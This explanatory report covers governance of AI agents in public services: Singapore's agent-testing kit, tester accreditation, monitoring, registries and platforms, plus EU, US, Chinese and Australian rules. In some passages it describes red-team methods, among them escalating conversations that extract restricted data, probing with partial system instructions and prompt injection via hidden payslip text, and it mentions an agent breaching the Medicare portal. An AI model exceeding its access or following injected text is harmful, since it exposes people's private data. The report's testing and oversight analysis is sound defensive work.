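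The Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which IMDA launched on 14 October 2026, covers the actions agents take. Chee reports that it helps testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and added case studies to the kit.

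AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. A team in the welfare office might identify the disclosure of medical details as a risk, plant hospital letters in 300 test applications, and check the logs to see whether the agent opened any of the letters. It would repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model. The steps are sensible, but two offices could follow them and run very different tests, so an applicant would learn little from being told that an agent was "tested using IMDA's kit".

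An international standard could make test results easier to compare. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for common methods of benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

### Accrediting the testers

The AI Tester Accreditation Programme is meant to help organisations choose a testing firm. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). She said organisations asked to test their systems naturally wonder "who can I trust as a tester?" On 14 October the AI Verify Foundation named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

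To qualify, a firm must show that it can do the tests it offers and has the staff, finances and track record to keep doing them. The accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only specific kinds of testing, which may not include agents. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the launch, gives the January kit for language-model applications as an example of the guidelines the foundation would use to assess firms. The kit for agents appeared only on the day the foundation announced the first five accredited firms. A welfare office should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation includes agents before hiring it to test one.

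Singapore's scheme is not the only one. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, has opened an accreditation for firms that test the security of AI systems. That would help an office find someone to test its agent against prompt injection, but a security specialist may not be able to judge whether the agent explained an applicant's right to appeal.

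### Monitoring and incident reports

Testing before launch can't cover every situation, so an office also has to monitor the agent at work. Software can check every log for certain events, such as a call to a tool that the task didn't need, but a person has to look for errors of judgement. The random 5% of applications that caseworkers assess without the agent would provide about ten comparisons a week for this.

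A weekly sample of ten applications is too small to catch a sudden change. If an update raised the rate of serious errors from 1% to 5%, the sample would have only a 40% chance of containing even one. If the office checked 100 applications in the week after each update, it would expect to find about five errors instead of one, and could go back to the previous version. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 33 hours, which is reasonable if updates are rare. If the vendor changes the model every fortnight, the office may need to test each new version on old applications before letting it handle live ones.

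Incident reports can warn other offices about a fault they share. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, a provider will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner after a death. These reports go to regulators, while the public mostly learns of incidents from journalists or the companies involved, as it did in 2026 with the gym waitlist and the Medicare portal.

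A count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the agents handled. Ten wrongful refusals in 1,000 applications would be alarming, while ten in a million might be better than human caseworkers manage. An office that looks hard for errors will also report more of them than one that doesn't. Publishing only the counts could therefore make the more careful office look worse. Offices should also report the number of cases and how they searched for errors.

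### Public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing the algorithms they use. The government introduced it in 2021 and required central government departments to use it in 2024. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people, so the rent-support agent would probably need a record.

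Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part. The department explains what the tool does, who is responsible for it, how it fits into the decision, what data it uses, how people oversee it, and what the main risks are. A journalist or a charity that advises tenants could learn from the record that an agent reads payslips, and then ask how many it misreads.

The departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. The number has grown since, but readers can't tell whether a missing record means that a department has no such tool, has an exemption or hasn't done the paperwork. Each record also describes a tool at one point in time. To be useful, an agent's record would need updating whenever the office gives the agent a new tool or changes its permissions, since a new ability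 to send letters matters more to applicants than most of what is in the summary.

### Does assurance earn trust?

Singapore's government presents assurance as a way to build confidence in AI. Whether the public should be more confident depends on practical details.

In the Assurance Sandbox, the organisation whose product is being tested pays the tester, if anyone does, though IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation were working on covering part of the cost. AI Verify Foundation and IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* acknowledges that a tester may also work for free in the hope of later business. In both cases, the tester has a reason to keep the customer happy.

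There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Testing an agent is more complicated than measuring smoke, so AI testers probably have more room to make choices that favour their clients. Singapore could try the same arrangement for government agents, with a central fund and random assignment among accredited firms.

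The sandbox is weaker still on publication, because its results stay confidential to the organisation and its tester. Participants publish some details, such as how they designed the tests and what difficulties they had, but not how the product performed. AI Verify Foundation and IMDA see the results only if the participants agree, and a participant can choose to keep regulators out altogether. Confidentiality probably persuaded more companies to join, and other testers can learn from the published methods. But someone deciding whether to use one of the 30 applications can't tell whether it passed.

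A government agency has less excuse for secrecy than a company, because claimants can't go elsewhere. The UK's digital service has published accuracy figures for its chatbot, including the poor early ones. A welfare office could publish a similarly plain statement about its agent: "In September, an outside firm, which we paid, tested this version on 600 past applications. The agent made nine serious errors, two of which would have refused an eligible family." Applicants would learn more from this than from any certification logo.

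The programme accredits testing firms, not the products they test. The AI Verify Foundation says that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, and that the organisation buying the test remains responsible for the risk. Advertising may not make this clear, because a company could truthfully say that an accredited firm had tested its agent even if the agent had failed half the tests.

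Test results also go out of date. The AI Verify Foundation notes that an assessment covers the system as it was at the time, and excludes later changes, differences in how an organisation deploys it, and problems with other companies' systems connected to it. Suppose a firm tests the rent-support agent in November and the vendor replaces the model in December. The firm's accreditation might run until the following October, but its findings would no longer describe the agent in use. After a small change, an office could rerun a short set of tests. After a new model or tool, it should assume that the old result no longer holds until it has tested again.

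In its description of the programme, the foundation promises greater confidence among developers, deployers and users, but cites no research on whether people trust tested agents more. More trust is not always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, meaning trust in things that deserve it. An office could check whether test records lead to well-placed trust by showing some people a record with two wrongful refusals in 1,000 applications and others a record with 100, telling both groups that the records are hypothetical. If both groups were equally willing to use the agent, the record would be reassuring people regardless of the results it showed.

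## How do trials become shared platforms?

A shared platform is a system on which many agencies or teams run agents under central controls. Governments tend to create one by expanding a trial in stages, adding people, tools and systems as they build the controls for them. Singapore is partway through this process. Staff in its public healthcare sector already build agents on the sector's own platform, but the platform planned for the whole civil service was still in development in November 2026.

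### Agent sprawl

An office with one agent can keep its details in a spreadsheet. But suppose a welfare ministry has 40 teams that each build five agents, and some of those agents read the same tax records through accounts that different people set up. If the tax authority notices one of the 200 agents downloading thousands of records at night, finding out which team it belongs to may take days.

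IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents without central management "agent sprawl". It makes agents hard to trace to their source, and older agents may not work properly with newer ones. An officer might build an agent to remind applicants about missing payslips, then move to another ministry. The agent could keep sending reminders under last year's rules, with nobody left who remembers how it works.

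Sprawl is more likely now that people can build software without knowing how to program. In GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026), Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's chief technology officer, said this had opened "a Pandora's box" because people "might not know what they're dabbling with".

### GovTech's coding assistants

The best-documented case of a gradual expansion is GovTech's rollout of agents that write code. It gave developers Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and added Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026. IMDA's case study describes what GovTech did before each widening of access:

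| Who or what gained access | What GovTech did first |
|---|---|
| GovTech's own developers, on low-risk systems and without outside tools | Tested the agents against common failures and attacks, such as made-up output and compromised tool servers, and added technical controls |
| Approved outside tools for GovTech's developers, starting with the design program Figma | Set up central logging and monitoring, tried out a route to approved tool servers from an isolated environment, and attacked its own safeguards to check them |
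| Developers in other agencies | Took the same measures, and fixed early problems such as faulty network settings |
| Outside vendors and contractors | No extra condition listed, but they come after the other agencies |

GovTech was only beginning to expand beyond its own staff when IMDA published the case in May 2026, so the last two rows mostly describe plans. GovTech's developers also try each new tool before other agencies do. GovTech will choose later tools, such as the code-hosting service GitLab, according to demand and risk.

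IMDA suggests controlling a rollout by limiting who can use the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. Problems are easier to learn from if only one of these changes at a time. If GovTech had admitted contractors, connected GitLab and opened sensitive systems in the same week, it would have struggled to tell which change had caused a leak.

The conditions in the table are all things GovTech built or did, not results it had to achieve. IMDA doesn't say how many of the test attacks succeeded or how many incidents occurred in the first phase. Another government could copy the order of the steps but would have to decide for itself when to take the next one. It could set a rule in advance, for example that no new agency joins until staff have explained every security alert from the previous month.

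Coding is also a fairly safe place to start, because developers can check a program before anyone relies on it, whereas a letter to a benefit claimant gets no such check unless the office adds one. GovTech has built a review agent that flags bugs, security weaknesses and breaches of its rules. Chang also wants agencies to classify code by sensitivity, as they already do with data. An agent might then be free to rearrange a public web page but need closer review to edit the program that calculates pensions.

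### The AI Assistant Desk

The AI Assistant Desk would extend central controls from developers to about 150,000 public officers. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, described it in an interview with the Straits Times that The Star republished in June. Officers would get a personal assistant, a choice of approved AI tools and a set of customisable rules. A registry would track each agent's owner and activities, and automated checks would screen prompts and outputs for offensive language.

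The rules could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and could limit the number of recipients to prevent spam. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) presents these limits as settled, but it relies on the same interview, in which they were only possibilities.

Such limits are easy to enforce but have gaps. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with a blank page, and one that can't email outsiders may be able to send them the same information in a meeting invitation. Some agents also need exceptions. An agent that helps people apply for rent support isn't much use if it can never write to an applicant. The platform's managers would have to record each exception and give it an end date, or the common rules could gradually stop applying to most agents.

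Goh says the security layer stays the same when GovTech adds or replaces another company's AI tool. This is possible if the controls are outside the tool. For instance, if the government's mail server rejects agents' messages to outside addresses, it will do so whichever company's model wrote them. IMDA suggests that the servers connecting agents to other systems through the Model Context Protocol could similarly filter out sensitive data and log every exchange. The rules would still apply after a change of model, although the agents would need to be tested again.

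The wider rollout planned for late 2026 does not appear to have happened by early December. On 7 October, the government was still running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). On 4 November, Lau told Parliament that GovTech was still developing the registry, AsiaOne reports. GovTech's anniversary page (2026) also describes Desk as a platform in development.

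A delay may be sensible, because rare errors become common at this scale. More than half of the 150,000 officers already use Pair, the government's chatbot, regularly. Suppose 75,000 officers each gave an agent ten tasks a week, and one task in 10,000 went seriously wrong. There would be 75 serious errors a week. A pilot with 500 officers would produce about one a fortnight, which its managers could easily blame on bad luck.

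### What a registry entry should contain

Public accounts of Singapore's registry mention only an agent's activities, its owner or responsible officer, and the agency it belongs to. With those details, someone who discovers a problem knows whom to call. To decide whether to switch the agent off, she also needs to know what it can access and what would stop working without it.

IMDA recommends tracking each agent's permissions and recording whether it is acting independently or for a particular person. A fuller entry for the rent-support agent might look like this:

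| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Rent-support agent, version 3.2 |
| Owner | A named officer and a deputy, either of whom can switch it off |
| Purpose | Finds missing documents and drafts letters; does not decide claims |
| Acts for | The caseworker who opens the file, or the office during nightly checks |
| Supplier | Vendor, exact model version and emergency contact |
| Access | Reads one applicant's payslips and tax record; cannot send anything |
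| Approval | A caseworker approves each letter |
| Connections | Gets wages from a payslip reader that other agencies also use |
| Latest test | September: nine serious errors in 600 past applications |
| Fallback | Caseworkers check documents by hand |
| End date | 31 March, unless the owner renews it |

The end date deals with abandoned agents. If a registry holds 10,000 agents and 10% of their owners change jobs each year, about 1,000 agents a year will need a new owner. Some owners will forget to arrange this. If the system switches off every agent that isn't renewed by its end date, people will soon complain about the ones they still need, and the rest can stay off.

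The registry should also be hard to avoid. If registration is just a form, careless teams will skip it, and the agents most in need of attention will be missing. If agents can get a working login only by registering, none can open the case database without being on the list. The system should copy each agent's permissions from the actual access settings, because an owner may add a tool and forget to update the entry.

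### AgentSea

Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, runs AgentSea, a platform where public healthcare staff can create AI agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. Staff created more than 12,000 agents in just over two months, according to Synapxe's *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform*. A cardiologist with no coding experience built one that reviews patients' histories and flags relevant details before consultations. He says its output has been accurate but that he still has to verify it.

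At that pace, a central team couldn't assess every agent before use. Spending half an hour on each of the 12,000 would take one person 6,000 hours, or more than three years of work. AgentSea instead applies the same controls to every agent. Agents can use only approved tools and connections, and the platform keeps audit logs.

Staff have shared just over 300 of the agents for reuse, about 2.5% of the total. Reviewing each of these for half an hour would take around 150 hours, so it is practical to review agents more closely when staff share them. A colleague who borrows the cardiologist's agent won't know, as he does, what it tends to miss. Some private agents would also need a review, such as any that calculate doses.

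The 12,000 figure is the number of agents people created, which may be far more than they use. Many could be experiments that lasted an afternoon, and some may be little more than saved instructions for a chatbot. Synapxe was still exploring more complex agents, including one to process changes to employees' records and another to help with medication calculations. AgentSea is therefore good evidence that staff will build agents if they can, but it provides little evidence about how safely a shared platform can run powerful ones.

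### Chatbot platforms in Singapore, the US and Japan

Other government AI platforms began with chatbots. Singapore's AIBots lets officers create chatbots that draw on internal information, according to GovTech's *For government agencies*. The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, opened USAi in August 2025 with chat, coding help and document summaries. That year, Japan's Digital Agency gave its staff Gennai, which combined chat with applications for specific office tasks, such as searching the law. Both USAi and Gennai started out closer to AIBots than to Desk, though they may have added agents since.

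A chatbot platform needs some of the same controls as a platform for agents, such as a list of approved suppliers and rules on confidential data. But it doesn't need to manage logins that can change records in other systems, so a government that has run a chatbot platform successfully still has to work out how to manage those logins for agents.

### What agencies gain by sharing

Shared platforms save agencies from each having to build the same safeguards. GovTech already offers parts of such a platform. PlatformAI gives agencies access to approved commercial models with built-in safeguards, and Litmus is a shared service for testing AI applications, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. Small agencies that can't afford their own attack testers can use these services.

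Reuse may also save time. GovTech says agencies launched SG Culture Pass, a national campaign serving millions of people, in 11 months by combining more than ten existing GovTech products. This is only suggestive evidence, because the project didn't depend on agents and nobody knows how long it would have taken without reusing those products.

The clearest safety benefit of a shared platform is that an operator can stop an agent in one place. Suppose 30 agencies use the same payslip reader and someone discovers that hidden text in a payslip can take control of it. On a shared platform, an operator can stop the reader for every agency by cancelling one login. If each agency runs its own copy, someone has to contact 30 owners, and attackers can keep using the flaw wherever an owner doesn't respond.

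### When one failure reaches everyone

When a shared platform fails, it can also disrupt every agency that uses it at once. Suppose 50 agencies run separate systems, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. About five will fail in an average year, but they will almost never all fail together. If the agencies instead share a better-run platform with only a 2% chance of failing, the average falls to one agency a year, but when the platform fails, all 50 lose their AI agents on the same day. Welfare, tax and health offices would all need staff at once to do the work by hand.

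The platform may still be the better choice, since it cuts the average number of failures by four-fifths. Its managers can reduce the remaining danger by keeping agencies' data and logins separate, so that an attacker who breaks into one agency's systems can't easily reach the others.

They also have to test this separation. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering check whether an internal agent system gave employees information they had no right to see. According to IMDA, Knovel tested seven user accounts across the company's business areas. It used accounts with restricted access to hold long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. It also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see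 whether it would correct them. A government could run the same test by using a housing officer's account to ask about a neighbour's tax.

**Dependence on vendors.** Rules that still apply after a change of model make it easier to switch model suppliers, but they may not make it easier to switch the company that runs the underlying platform. GovTech's revised setup for coding agents uses a gateway managed by Cloudflare where one is available, and Synapxe developed AgentSea with Amazon Web Services. If moving the logs, logins and connections to another supplier would take two years, the current supplier can raise its prices with little risk of losing the customer. A government could ask for records of these in a standard format from the start, and occasionally run a few agents on a second supplier's system to check that a move is possible.

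Logs of what agents do also contain a lot about the staff who use them. A shared platform would let managers compare override rates and response times, which IMDA recommends tracking, across the whole civil service. But a caseworker who rejects three times as many drafts as her colleagues may be the only one who checks the payslips. If she expects trouble for standing out, she may start approving more drafts, which would defeat the purpose of tracking her. The employer should tell staff what it records and who can see it, and examine the rejected drafts before judging the person who rejected them.

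Officers who dislike the monitoring or find the approved tools slow may use unregistered tools of their own. An officer could give case notes to a personal agent on her phone, and neither the registry nor the platform's logs would record it. Singapore's authorities warned in November against giving personal agents the broad access and implicit trust people might give a human assistant, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). A government can block known services on office computers, but not easily on private phones. It may learn more by asking officers what they use and why, with a promise not to punish honest answers. It can then add the missing features to the approved tools.

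### Which changes need a new review?

On a shared platform, somebody will be changing something most weeks, so the managers need to decide which changes require another review. IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger. For the rent-support agent, they might be:

- **Technical:** the vendor updates the model, or the office gives the agent a new tool.
- **Environmental:** many applicants start to send income statements from delivery apps instead of payslips.
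- **Performance:** caseworkers reject twice as many of its drafts as they did last month.
- **Regulatory:** a new law restricts the use of tax records.

IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full governance review for material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

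Sorting changes by type can miss important ones. Someone who shortens the agent's instructions might delete the line telling it to get the applicant's consent before submitting a form. This would be classed as a prompt refinement, but it could matter more than a new model. It is safer to rerun a short set of tests after every change and use the results to decide whether the change needs a fuller review.

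An agent can also get worse even if nobody changes it. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires using a client's past answers and policy documents. IMDA reports that the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents. The company fixed this by organising the documents with their versions and expiry dates, so that the system selects only current ones. A welfare office could have the same problem if its agent used last year's income ceiling, so it should update the agent's documents on the day a rule changes.

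On a shared platform, a change that is harmless for one team may cause errors for another. Suppose the team that runs the payslip reader starts reporting wages by the week instead of by the month. A wage of $1,800 a month correctly becomes about $415 a week. But if the agents in 12 other agencies still read the figure as monthly, they may approve applicants who earn too much to qualify. The registry's list of connections would show whom to warn. Releasing the change to one agency for a week would also reveal the problem before it reached the other 11.

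Urgent security fixes can't wait for a full review, since attackers may already be using the flaw. The platform's managers could install such a fix after a short test, complete the review within a few days and keep the old version ready in case the fix breaks something. If the old version is too dangerous to restore, staff have to do the work manually instead.

Some changes are large enough to count as a new system. According to GovInsider, the GovTech primer on agents suggests adding agent functions to AIBots and to VICA, the government's existing chat assistant. People could then file taxes, apply for grants or withdraw pension savings through the chat. The chat window would look much the same, but a misunderstanding could now lead to a wrong tax return instead of just a wrong answer. Agencies should review such an upgrade from the beginning, starting with whether the task suits an agent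 at all.

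## Should rules for agents be voluntary or binding?

Most rules written specifically for AI agents are voluntary. An organisation can ignore them without penalty as long as it obeys general laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination. The EU has gone furthest towards binding duties, but the most demanding ones don't apply until December 2027. Governments don't yet know enough to write detailed technical rules that will last, which is a good reason to start with guidance. But people who never chose to use an agent can't count on its deployer to take precautions voluntarily. A few simple duties, such as reporting serious incidents and naming an accountable person, are therefore better suited to law than detailed instructions on testing.

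### Who has to do what

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main duties of a deployer | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: IMDA's framework for agents | Nobody | Limit the agent's powers, have people approve high-stakes actions, inform users | None under the framework; other laws still apply |
| Singapore: Personal Data Protection Act | Private organisations | Protect personal data, report serious breaches | Fine of up to S$1 million, or 10% of turnover in Singapore if that is higher |
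| EU: AI Act's high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs, tell the people affected | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; each country decides how far to fine public bodies |
| US: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Identify, measure and manage risks | None under the framework; other laws still apply |
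| China: guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Nobody directly; they guide officials and industry | Keep agents safe and controllable, follow standards | Depends on other laws and future mandatory standards |
| Australia: addendum on agents for government | Federal agencies | Name accountable people, oversee agents, explain decisions | An internal government matter, with no fine set by law |
| Australia: planned law on advanced AI | Developers of the most advanced models | None announced | "Significant" penalties, with no amounts announced |

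A binding rule can leave out the organisation that decides what an agent may do. Australia's planned law would cover the company that trained the model inside the rent-support agent, but not the welfare office that sets the agent's limits. Singapore's framework is written for organisations like the welfare office, but following it is voluntary.

### Singapore's framework and existing law

A Singapore bank can legally ignore IMDA's framework, but its agent's actions may still put it in breach of other laws. If the agent leaks customers' details, for example, the bank may have breached the Personal Data Protection Act. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July that employers that use AI to choose staff will have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act once it takes effect. The ministry also pointed to laws against online crime and to guidelines for healthcare and finance.

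These laws cover an agent's actions unevenly. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act doesn't apply to public agencies, such as a government welfare office, which follow separate government rules. When Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked about fully automated decisions that materially affect people, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information did not commit to requiring human oversight.

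Yeo also asked what level of risk would lead the government to regulate. MDDI replied that this depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures are effective. It gave the example of manipulated election content, which Parliament restricted by law. These factors are sensible, but a company couldn't use them to predict when its agent would come under a new law. In May, another MP, Sylvia Lim, had asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and MDDI did not name a trigger. When an MP later asked about tighter requirements for agents, MDDI referred the MP to its July reply.

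### What Singapore decided in October 2026

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal prompted at least three Singapore MPs to ask how their government was managing the risks of agents. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, replied on 6 October that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next day, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing rules cover agents and are under review.

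The review was already at least a year old. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) gave almost the same answer to an MP who had asked for its specific plan to regulate agents. Between the two answers, the government published its voluntary framework, a revision of it and new voluntary security guidance. A week after the October 2026 statements, it added a voluntary testing kit and voluntary accreditation for testers.

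The ministers announced no new legal duty and no date for finishing the review, but Tan Kiat How said the government would keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules for possible updates. Binding rules may also come sector by sector. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*, reports that sectoral regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore has issued guidelines on managing AI risk and intends to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

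### How an agent becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so an agent that books meetings may face few duties while a very similar one that assesses benefit claims is classified as high-risk.

An agent can be classed as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as certain medical devices. It can also be classed as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and decisions about essential public benefits.

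The Act exempts some systems on the list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. An agent that sorts uploaded documents by type might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses their personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour. An agent that uses an applicant's income and family details to estimate whether she is eligible would probably be profiling her, so it would be high-risk even if a caseworker made the final decision.

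The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption and has to document its reasons. A provider could save a lot of money by describing an eligibility check as document preparation, and a regulator might not read those reasons until something had gone wrong.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the vendor may not have intended them for any particular job. Suppose a small council buys an office assistant for writing emails, then connects it to its benefits database and has it assess claims. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, the council can legally become the system's provider because it changed the purpose to a high-risk one. It would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment, which few councils could do well. Such a change usually requires a development project with conventional software, but an agent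 may need only a new login and a paragraph of instructions.

A deployer that does not change the system's purpose has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee the system, and generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the systems on the list.

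### The EU timetable

The Act applies in stages, and the amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The dates most relevant to agents are:

- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.
- **2 February 2025:** bans on some practices begin, including manipulation that causes significant harm.
- **2 August 2025:** duties begin for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside an agent.
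- **2 August 2026:** providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- **2 December 2027:** duties begin for high-risk systems on the Annex III list.
- **2 August 2028:** duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products.

The original dates for the two high-risk groups were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready.

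The high-risk duties generally apply to systems already in use only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A welfare office that launched an agent in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three more years to comply than one that launched in January 2028. A new model or a wider set of tools might count as a significant change and end the delay, but it isn't obvious which of an agent's frequent updates would qualify.

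### The United States

The US has no general federal law on AI agents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) offers organisations a voluntary method for managing AI risks, and the agency's newer work on agent identity and security is also meant to produce voluntary standards. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection still apply when a company uses an agent.

The White House has also relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to measures such as testing models for security risks before release, and more companies joined later. The federal government has continued to favour this approach. The commitments mostly concern model developers, so a bank or a welfare office can learn little from them about which of an agent's actions need approval.

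Some states have made their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Like Australia's plan, the act targets developers more than deployers.

### China

Three Chinese authorities, including the internet regulator, issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines describe 19 typical uses, in areas from scientific research to public services, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls this the first time China has systematically treated agents as a separate subject of governance, after several years of rules aimed mainly at generative AI.

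The guidelines both promote agents and control them, according to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. They make safety and reliability minimum requirements and call for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. They also encourage agencies and companies to begin with easy uses and move gradually to harder ones, much as Western guidance does.

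The guidelines could still lead to binding duties, because they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Existing law covers some of what agents do. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, for example, people can refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights if a company made it solely by automated means. The State Council's 2026 work plan also calls for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

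*Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts China's "top-down approach" with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. The contrast is fair for the choice of uses, since the Chinese government picked 19 priorities while Singapore's IMDA lets each deployer choose. It is weaker on enforcement, because China's guidelines also rely on industry self-discipline, and for now neither country's document sets out a detailed list of offences for deployers.

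### Australia's two approaches

Australia has one document on AI agents for its government agencies and a separate plan for companies that build advanced models. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes itself as best-practice guidance that agencies are expected to apply, but some of its criteria are things agencies "must" do.

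These include making a person accountable for each agent's decisions, even when the agent reaches them over several steps without supervision. Agencies must also ensure that people can intervene, and must explain how the system makes decisions. DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* says agencies "should", but need not, set rules for what an agent may remember, how long it keeps the information and how staff can delete it. For the rent-support agent, these rules would determine whether last year's hospital letter is still in its memory when the applicant returns.

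"Must" is stronger than the wording of a voluntary framework, but a claimant can't sue an agency merely for failing to follow a technical standard. How binding the standard is in practice depends on whether senior officials or auditors check that agencies follow it. The DTA also suggests recording a model's written reasoning to help explain its decisions, though such reasoning can be inaccurate.

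The government's approach to companies has changed several times. In September 2024, the Minister for Industry and Science (2024) published a voluntary safety standard and consulted on mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses. The government didn't go ahead with the guardrails, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws, with targeted changes where needed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes this approach as proportionate and responsive to new risks.

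The Medicare breach shifted Australian politics towards binding rules. On 10 November 2026, seven weeks after telling the public about the breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory safeguards for developers of the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. Parliament still has to pass the legislation.

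The plan is closely tailored to the portal breach, which a developer's own agent caused and the developer was slow to report. It would do much less about a bank or a council that gives an ordinary agent too much access. A government that waits for an incident before making binding rules may end up with good rules that cover only that kind of incident.

### The UAE's drive for adoption

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was accelerating plans to embed autonomous AI in government services, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (June 2026). Experts warned that governance would have to move from policy documents to working controls.

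Adoption targets can help by giving an agency a reason to connect old databases, train staff and settle disputes that might otherwise delay a useful service for years. But they can also encourage officials to launch services that aren't ready. Suppose a ministry has to put agents into 20 services by December and only 15 have passed their tests by November. The minister will easily notice if the ministry launches only 15. If it launches all 20, the errors in the last five may go undetected for months, and claimants will suffer most of the harm.

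If safeguards are only advisory, a target can bind officials more strongly in practice, because their careers may depend on meeting it. A government could reduce this conflict by counting a service toward the target only after outside testers have measured its error rate and claimants have a working way to appeal. It could also set targets for results, such as fewer eligible people giving up on the rent form. An agency would then get no credit for adding an agent that made the service worse.

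### The case for voluntary guidance

Singapore's government is the clearest proponent of starting with guidance. In July, MDDI said that sector guidelines may not require compliance at first but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. When asked in February about mandatory content filters and audits, MDDI (2026) said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. Without a reliable test for agents, a law that requires testing may produce paperwork without making them safer.

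Guidance is also much faster to revise. IMDA revised its framework after four months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before agents built on language models were in wide use, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than six and a half years after that proposal.

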